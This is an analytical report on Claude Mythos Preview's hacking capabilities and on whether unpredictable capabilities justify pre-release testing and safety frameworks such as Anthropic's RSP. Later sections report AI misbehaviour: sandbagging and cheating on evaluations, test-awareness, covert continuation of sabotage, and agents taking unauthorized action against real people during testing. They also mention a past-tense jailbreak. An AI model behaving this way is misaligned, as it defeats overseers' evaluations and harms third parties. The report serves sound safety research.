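Anthropic also estimated how sharply the new model departed from the trend in general capability, rather than in hacking. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, combining scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted one line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and a second line from there to Mythos Preview. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first (the slope ratio), depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview was used as the breakpoint. This means Anthropic's best score rose that many times as fast in the later period.

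The range is wide partly because the second line is based on very few models. With the latest breakpoint, that line does little more than connect the previous record-setter to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score also had large error bars, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. Anthropic said its greatest source of uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and that it did not know whether later models would continue the faster trend. Another reason for caution about the ratio is that a similar method often detected accelerations that had not happened in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

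Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from earlier AI models. It had interviewed the people involved, but said it could not publish the details because the research was sensitive. Some early staff claims about Mythos Preview's own contributions to research turned out to be exaggerated when the company followed them up. If Anthropic's explanation of the gains is right, it was better placed than outsiders to expect an above-trend model.

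### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation included capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview completed the expert-level tasks 73% of the time, while no model could complete them before April 2025.

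Each of these tasks tests a narrow skill, so AISI also used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

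Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. However, its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

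AISI had tested an early version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the early version, though with so few attempts the rise could be partly luck. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement came without a new model release, so anyone who had read only the first report would have underestimated the model.

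AISI could also compare the results with an earlier forecast. It measures how long a human expert would need to complete the hacking tasks that models can do with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated internally that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

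It is also unclear how far Mythos Preview exceeded them. Only six tasks in the collection would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. The test could therefore show that the model was well above the trend line, but the tasks were not hard enough to find the limit of its ability.

### Developing exploits

The fullest outside comparison is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can develop exploits, into an index like the one it uses for general capability. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

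The two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain. Epoch AI also had to use some scores that developers reported for their own models, and to estimate the highest achievable score on tests that contain impossible tasks. One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 real vulnerabilities, and its creators think only 60% to 70% of them can lead to the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI set the maximum at 65% and found that this choice had little effect on its results. Even at the low end of the interval, the model is three months ahead of schedule.

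Much of what is now known about the gap comes from two benchmarks released after the launch. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on both. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did twice with a proprietary setup. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic employees wrote the report and ran the Claude models, but academic researchers led the development of both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the Claude results and transcripts. The model starts with a known vulnerability in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well it can find new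 ones.

### Finding flaws, and the effect of spending

Several counts appear to show that Mythos Preview greatly improved the search for flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on June 2, that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in April, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of them to Mythos.

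But Project Glasswing gave organizations both a new model and up to $100 million to spend on using it. At the price Anthropic set for use after the preview, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output. If the same organizations had spent as much on running Opus 4.6 over the same code, they would also have found many more flaws than in 2025, though nobody knows how many. To measure the new model's contribution, researchers would have to give several models the same code and the same budget.

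The security company XBOW has come closest to this. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than GPT-5.5 at identifying security problems in websites when both models had only the source code to work from. XBOW also noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run and probably the better choice for most purposes. A defender looking for flaws can spend the savings on searching more code or searching the same code again.

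#### The curl scan

The most widely cited disappointment involved curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the case in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

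Stenberg also gave reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs had already been found. The report also described about twenty bugs, with barely any false positives. Stenberg pointed out that results from one project cannot establish how the model performs on others.

Mythos Preview found little in this scan of curl, and it missed real flaws that another AI system could detect. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that the project fixed 18 more vulnerabilities in June, one of which dated from 2001. The security company AISLE had found six of them with its own AI system. Stanislav Fort of AISLE noted in a comment on the security tester's essay that the company ran its scan after curl had fixed what Mythos found. The comparison is between whole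 systems, however, including the instructions, tools and computing time that people gave each model.

Anthropic's tools later did better on curl, then worse again. In the autumn, an Anthropic employee used the company's new scanning service to find a high-severity flaw that Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time. Then, in November, the service reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project at once. The maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* on daniel.haxx.se. They judged 36 of the others to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg didn't know which model the service used, so these results can't be used to judge Mythos Preview.

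#### The test of small models

AISLE had also challenged the launch claims directly. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected a prominent example from Anthropic's launch, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another got partway. Fort concluded that the system security experts build around a model matters more than the model itself.

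However, AISLE had done much of the searching for the small models. Mythos Preview started with a whole program, while the small models received the relevant piece of code, some context and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about what to consider. In a more realistic test, the security firm Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw in any trial, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. Most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed the models to the right function within the file.

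A second objection is that a model that calls everything dangerous will detect every real flaw. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six of the models both the original FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. Someone would have to sort through the false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it produces fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

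AISLE's experiment shows that models could recognize some of the showcased flaws for a few cents once someone had narrowed the search. In a follow-up, the company rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models and a system that narrowed the search automatically. It did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way. Fort also acknowledged that the tests did not involve building working exploits, where Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest.

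### Was the launch hype?

Critics had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Anthropic said its own product was too powerful to sell freely, and at first it held nearly all the evidence. The cybersecurity section takes up only seven of the system card's roughly 245 pages, and its benchmarks compare the model only with older Claude models. Elsewhere Anthropic did compare the model with competitors. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it beat GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several popular benchmarks. But the card did not show whether rival models had similar hacking skills.

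Anthropic had put more detail in the red team's post, which is part of the answer. Cheng and colleagues also explain that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out, and that Anthropic published comparisons with rival models once two such benchmarks existed. The lack of a suitable benchmark explains why Anthropic had no good score to report, but it could still have run a competitor's model on its Firefox test.

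Several of the people in the dispute had a commercial interest in it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who called the launch marketing hype, relied mainly on research by AISLE, a company he advises. AISLE sells a system for finding flaws, and Anthropic has since launched a product that does the same. Some critics also claimed more than their evidence showed. flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos* treats the curl scan as confirmation that the real threat comes from the systems humans design around a model, not from Anthropic's expensive model itself. By contrast, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, despite its title, notes that AISLE's test and a similar one left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building usable exploits.

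Another common argument was that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and no disaster had followed. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that Glasswing members received. Also, scores on several of the benchmarks were already near the maximum. The difference between the models was large on ExploitBench, where scores could still rise.

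Anthropic's claim of a leap has held up well for writing exploits but is less well supported for finding flaws. The model is clearly very good at finding them, but the launch post reports thousands of discoveries without showing how many an earlier model would have made with the same money. Anthropic had good evidence for caution, and its way of announcing that caution was also excellent publicity.

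### In which sense the capability was unexpected

By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview's hacking skills were unexpected in the weakest sense, because the company did not explicitly train for them. Outsiders cannot check this claim without seeing the training data. XBOW found that the model was especially good at working from source code, which fits the explanation that its hacking skills came from general coding ability. But Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills for some time and had good reason to expect that better coding would improve them.

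Nobody has shown that the ability was emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, which would require results from a series of smaller, similarly trained models. Full takeovers on ExploitBench rose from none to 21, but a takeover is an all-or-nothing result, which Schaeffer and colleagues warned can make gradual progress look sudden. The benchmark also scores intermediate stages, and Opus 4.6 had already reached some of them. Its two Firefox exploits were another sign that the ability was developing.

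The best evidence is for the third meaning, that the model exceeded a forecast. AISI made its estimate in February, before the announcement, and Mythos Preview beat it by a wide margin. Epoch AI drew its trend line afterwards but reached a similar conclusion about exploits. Both expectations came from outside Anthropic. The company's launch post and the cybersecurity section of its system card contain no forecast from before training, so it is impossible to tell how far the model exceeded the company's own expectations.

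The older models' abilities seem to have gone unnoticed for longer than Mythos Preview's. Anthropic identified the new model's main hacking skills within six weeks of first using it internally, although AISI's results suggest that more computing time would have revealed more. AISLE's experiments and the hundreds of fixes in curl suggest that models already on the market could find many flaws, but few people had paid to use them for that. Some of the alarm in April was probably about an ability that had been available for months.

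### What later releases showed

Later models soon overtook Mythos Preview. Anthropic released its successor, Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, and Epoch AI judged it modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks in simulated environments, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was generally available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later saturated ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had stood out in May.

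This pattern fits a model whose capabilities arrived several months ahead of an already steep trend. In May, Anthropic's researchers called the model's exploit skills a "step-change", and in June the company wrote that Mythos Preview "continues a long-term trend". The two descriptions are compatible, but they have different implications for policy. A step-change suggests an emergency caused by one model, while a steep trend would give governments and software companies a reason to prepare whether or not any particular model surprised its developer.

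The plan to give defenders a head start depended on how soon other models would catch up. AISI later tested a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. Its cyber skills were 4 to 7 months behind those of the best models, while open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, so it had not reached Mythos Preview's level.

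Anthropic also moved toward wider access faster than its warnings suggested. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it announced about 150 new partners and said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. That month's system card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, described breaking Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded program with three levels of access, open to security professionals who could show that they qualified.

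## Whether unpredictability supports testing before release

Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills before the public could use the model, which is how testing before release is supposed to work. But the company already had tests for hacking, and the argument for testing also has to account for dangers that nobody has prepared a test for.

The classic version of the argument comes from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. It concerns highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. The "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", as they call it, is that such abilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them, both during development and after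 release. They infer that regulation may fail to prevent severe harm if it doesn't require enough testing before release. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arise without warning.
2. Tests can find them.
3. Tests before release find them early enough to matter.
4. Developers should therefore test models before releasing them.

Release is an important deadline for testing because people can copy and share a model once they have its weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. If Meta had then discovered a dangerous ability, it could not have taken the model back.

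### Whether dangers arise without warning

A developer has a reason to test a model before release whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, whether or not abilities emerge suddenly. Besides emergence, which they acknowledge is contested, Anderljung and colleagues cite the enormous number of tasks that a general model might be good at, and the abilities that users have found and developers did not expect.

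Models would still need testing even if forecasts were better. Carmakers crash-test cars even when their engineers have a good idea of the result. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said after testing GPT-5.5 that hacking skill could increase further quickly if it is a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy. This prediction is a good reason to test the next model for hacking. Unpredictability adds a reason to test models that nobody suspects of being dangerous, and to look for dangers that existing trends don't suggest.

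Unpredictability does not show that any particular model is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden capability exists. Anderljung and colleagues consider a capability dangerous only if access to it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. If people can easily find instructions for a weapon elsewhere, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

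### Dangers without a test

The claim that tests can find dangerous capabilities is harder to defend. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of trying to prove that a model cannot lie. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that it can, but if it never lies, the testers know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

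If the hundred tests were a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used, the testers could be 95% confident that the model lies in fewer than about 3% of them. With millions of users, that could still be many lies. But the tests are not a random sample, because evaluators choose them with particular dangers in mind.

The think tank compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are and leave any they miss for users to find. One of its examples, which Anderljung and colleagues also use, is the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, a user discovered that this string made the model malfunction. The fault was harmless, but an evaluator probably wouldn't have thought to test for it.

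The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has more serious examples. Researchers got around models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study, fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. These examples concern safeguards and conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden capabilities, but they show that a model can change in an important way without the usual tests detecting it.

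Researchers have been thinking about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control for years, so evaluators may already have tests for many of the worst dangers, as Anthropic did for hacking. The objection that tests are missing is strongest for harms nobody has anticipated.

One response to unpredictability is to give experts time to explore a model without a fixed list of things to test. Anderljung and colleagues recommend outside testers who have experience with the latest models, enough money and time, and access close to what real users would have. They warn that shallow audits can create "false assurance". In November 2024, AISI announced a bounty for new evaluations, which invites people outside the institute to think of dangers its own staff have missed.

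Another reply is to run a wide range of tests. Complex harmful tasks draw on ordinary skills such as programming, planning and laboratory knowledge, so a sharp rise in one of these can alert evaluators to a danger they had not considered. They would still have to investigate whether the model poses that danger. Even a large team of experts will try far fewer things in a few weeks than the public will after release.

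### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

Evaluators can test for the right danger and still miss it if they do not elicit the model's full ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound that someone can exceed with better tools, more computing power or a better understanding of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which METR found that, on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

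The most detailed recent evidence comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which varied the limit that evaluators set on an agent's tokens. About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that AISI also used to test Mythos Preview, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

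AISI's estimates of the length of hacking task that models can reliably complete also depend on the token budget. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If a safety framework called for stronger safeguards once a model could do a full day's hacking work, the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on the budget.

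Low limits on computing time in tests can also cause surprises. Newer models gained more from extra computing time than older ones, so a fixed limit increasingly understated progress. With the higher limit, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly may therefore have been present in earlier models but undetected by the tests.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires no particular technical knowledge from the user. Evaluators can raise the budget too, but AISI found that each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate, so even modest gains on hard tasks require exponentially more tokens.

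More computing time doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a health care benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The benefit is largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A score that has levelled off is much better evidence of a model's limits than one that was still rising when the tokens ran out. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to determine how large a budget must be for the result to be informative. It is also developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

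A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Cheating can instead raise a model's score above its actual skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An inflated score does not necessarily hide a danger, but it is harder to interpret.

Developers can allow for weak elicitation with a safety margin, treating a model as more capable than its score suggests. Anderljung and colleagues would exempt a model from special restrictions only if severe harm were extremely unlikely even after users had substantially enhanced it. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. In AISI's hacking tests, the budget alone changed the estimated task length by a factor of seven, so a margin of 20% or 50% would have been far too small.

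### What a clean result is worth

A simple calculation shows how missing tests and weak elicitation affect the assurance a test provides. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a particular dangerous capability, and let s be the probability that the test detects that capability when it is present. Assume the test gives no false alarms.

A model can pass because it lacks the capability, which has probability 1 − p, or because it has the capability and the test misses it, which has probability p(1 − s). The total probability of passing is 1 − ps. The probability that a model that passes has the capability is therefore p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). The table applies the formula to 1,000 hypothetical models.

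| Prior probability (p) | Chance of detection (s) | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Risk left after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous (a prior probability of 10%) and a test detects 90% of them, 10 dangerous models pass along with the 900 harmless ones. About 1.1% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If the test detects only 30% of the dangerous models, 70 of them pass and the share rises to about 7.2%.

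When a model does something its developer did not expect, the developer learns that it misunderstood the model, and should usually think other unexpected abilities more likely. This raises p, the probability that a model is dangerous. It may also lower s, the probability that the test catches a dangerous model, because the developer designed its tests with the same faulty understanding. Suppose p rises from 1% to 10% and s falls from 90% to 30%. The test then catches 30 dangerous models per thousand tested instead of 9, so it is more worth running. But the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises about 70-fold, from 0.1% to 7.2%, so a pass is much less reassuring.

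Repeating a weak test can help. Five independent tests, each with a 30% chance of detection, would reduce the remaining risk from 7.2% to about 1.8%. But tests are rarely independent. If an ability appears only after 50 million tokens and all five tests stop at 10 million, the last four add nothing. Varying the methods, testers and budgets is therefore more useful than repeating the same test alone.

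False alarms barely change the risk that remains after a pass, but they make a positive result less reliable. In the case with a 10% prior and 90% detection, suppose the test also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. The risk after a pass is still only 1.2%, but half of the models the test flags are harmless. Positive results therefore also need checking, because a company that withheld every flagged model would hold back many harmless ones.

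These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody can measure the chance of detecting an ability that nobody has thought of. Researchers can estimate it roughly by hiding something in a model and seeing whether others find it. AISI has used such an exercise, called an auditing game, to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging. But someone has to think of the thing to hide, so the results may overstate the chance of detecting an ability that nobody foresaw.

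Developers and their critics already disagree about quantities like these. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment. It argued that its assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model, which is a claim about s, the chance that a test detects a problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined that argument and said that current assessments are not critical because p, the prior risk, is low: models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. The dispute is about the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but the same logic applies. If the prior risk is very low, little risk remains even after a poor test, but the test then provides little of the reassurance.

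### Harm before release

Tests before release can come too late even if they work. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-release testing suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can also harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an AI agent could pursue a goal nobody intended. METR recommends testing at least before widespread internal use, securing the weights earlier, and telling the public more about unreleased models. It still considers pre-deployment testing likely necessary, though not sufficient.

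Some models may never reach the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a model in Anthropic's August report that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and only for internal use. A rule that applied only at public release would never cover it. Yet nearly every AI bill in the US Congress focuses on evaluation before public release, according to Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Evaluators have begun to examine models inside companies. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* discusses an exercise in which METR assessed models that developers were still using only internally.

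This objection is mostly about the deadline for testing. Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that thieves could take a model before release, and they suggested testing partly trained versions as well. Earlier tests are less complete, however, because the model is unfinished and nobody has had much time with it. Testing can also cause harm itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during testing, to an extent the institute did not anticipate.

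#### Mythos Preview's 24-hour review

Anthropic's alignment review of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours, which made long tasks with network access difficult to test. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out that the most concerning behavior emerged only after the review, when Anthropic was monitoring the model's internal use. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they conclude that pre-deployment evaluation is still necessary but cannot be the "center of gravity" for controlling AI. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live records of what models do, procedures for handling incidents, and permissions that developers have to renew.

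Some people also doubt that passing a pre-release test means as much as it used to. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had considered that it might be in a test, without saying so. This happened more often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

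Test results also depend on how testers set up the situation. Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage when AISI gave it a research task that contained none, but when sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, often covertly. An evaluator who ran only the first kind of test would have reported much more reassuring results.

This evidence supports the institute's view more strongly for conduct than for capabilities. A company may have to watch a model for weeks in ordinary work to learn how it tends to behave, whereas testers can check a capability directly by asking the model to attack a practice network and giving it a large budget. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions that Anthropic was using internally before it announced the model, so they support a longer and more realistic trial before release as well as monitoring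 afterwards. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### Abilities that grow after release

A model's abilities can increase after its developer has tested it. According to Anderljung and colleagues, this can happen when users fine-tune a model on specialized data, find better prompts, connect it to search engines and other tools, or build it into a larger program. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. In its first report on AI trends, in December 2025, AISI found that better access to tools consistently improved results on its hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

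Even on the day of release, the product may differ from the version outsiders tested. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI evaluated them, and that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

One response to unpredictability is to keep testing after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lightweight risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. If the first assessment is inconclusive, they would limit who can obtain the weights and monitor the model closely, perhaps for a year. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly. This schedule would catch improvements that come from new tools or techniques, but three months is a long interval when AISI's estimate of hacking ability has been doubling in less than five months.

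Staged release also lets a developer learn from real use while few people have access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The early users need to be trustworthy, but that makes them less like the people the developer is worried about. Security companies looking for flaws in their own software will learn a lot about how well a model hacks, and probably much less about how a fraudster might use it.

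Monitoring only works if someone does it, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that fewer than half of organizations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance over time. Among small firms, 9% do. These figures describe customers rather than developers, who can watch activity on their own servers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer see how they use it. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls for thorough elicitation before release when developers plan to publish weights.

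### Testing more, relying on tests less, or not building

Unpredictability gives developers a strong reason to test more. Anderljung and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks and dangerous capabilities before deployment. The objections to testing are mostly reasons to improve it by starting earlier, spending more on elicitation, inviting outsiders and continuing after release. But repeating the same test on the same low budget may add little. Testing also costs money and delays useful products, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation could slow innovation or concentrate power in a few companies. The case for more testing is therefore strongest for the most capable models and the most serious harms.

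The evidence also supports relying less on passing test results. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says safety regimes that depend on testing for specific capabilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are "not a sufficient solution". It quotes AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, as saying it would not designate any system as "safe". The Centre recommends several layers of protection, including legal liability, controls on computer hardware and internationally supervised research facilities. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to list every danger in advance, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm from AI can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice or company.

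Companies can also restrict access to a model because they do not know what other people might get it to do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls this a rational hedge and treats the gap in elicitation as the best argument for it. A company that does this relies less on tests, but it still needs them to decide which models to restrict and which customers to trust.

It takes more to show that a company should not build a model at all. METR says that developers should forecast what a future model will be able to do and avoid building one that their protections cannot safely handle. One reason it gives is that once a company has trained a model, someone may steal the weights, even if the company has ended public access and internal use. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers experiment on small versions before training a model and take steps to avoid building ones with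 dangerous capabilities. If a finished model poses severe risks that the developer cannot reduce, they say the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it.

Unpredictability makes it hard for a developer to foresee a dangerous ability and decide not to train the model. A developer that cannot foresee the ability needs a more general rule. Anderljung and colleagues propose avoiding large jumps, for example by limiting how far a developer may increase computing power beyond what it used for its largest model known to be safe. Smaller steps should make experience with the last model a better guide to the next. But a modest increase in computing power can still produce a large gain in a particular skill, and a model can improve after training if users let it work for longer.

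The argument for not building therefore also depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could stop it. In the worst case in the table, a model that has passed its tests still has a 7.2% chance of having a dangerous capability. A company might reasonably accept that chance if the likely harm is limited, it can monitor every user, and it can withdraw the model within hours. If the capability could help someone start a pandemic and the company intends to publish the weights, the same chance is a strong reason not to go ahead.

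## What safety commitments say about unforeseen capabilities, and how they have changed

In a safety framework, a company commits in advance to how it will handle a dangerous model, which is hard to do for dangers nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest example of this difficulty, because it was the first framework of its kind and Anthropic has published every version and a record of the changes. The company relied first on fixed testing intervals, then on a rule that doubt counts against a model, and later on case-by-case arguments.

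### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below. The company placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

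Unlike the strictest biosafety levels, which cover known germs, Anthropic's higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

To avoid missing dangerous capabilities that emerged between tests, Anthropic set testing intervals and a safety margin. It would test again whenever a model's effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better prompts. The margin was a sixfold difference in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous, so a model that had only just passed would be tested again before it reached the danger level.

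Testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute works only if abilities improve fairly smoothly with compute. The tests would have missed a skill that went from harmless to dangerous within a single step. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but said it might need numerical predictions later.

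The best-known part of the policy was Anthropic's promise to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. The company called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to British government proposals. Anthropic also said in the policy that it would not be acceptable for its language models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did.

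Anthropic's policy originally made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the policy's second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

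### Making doubt count against the model

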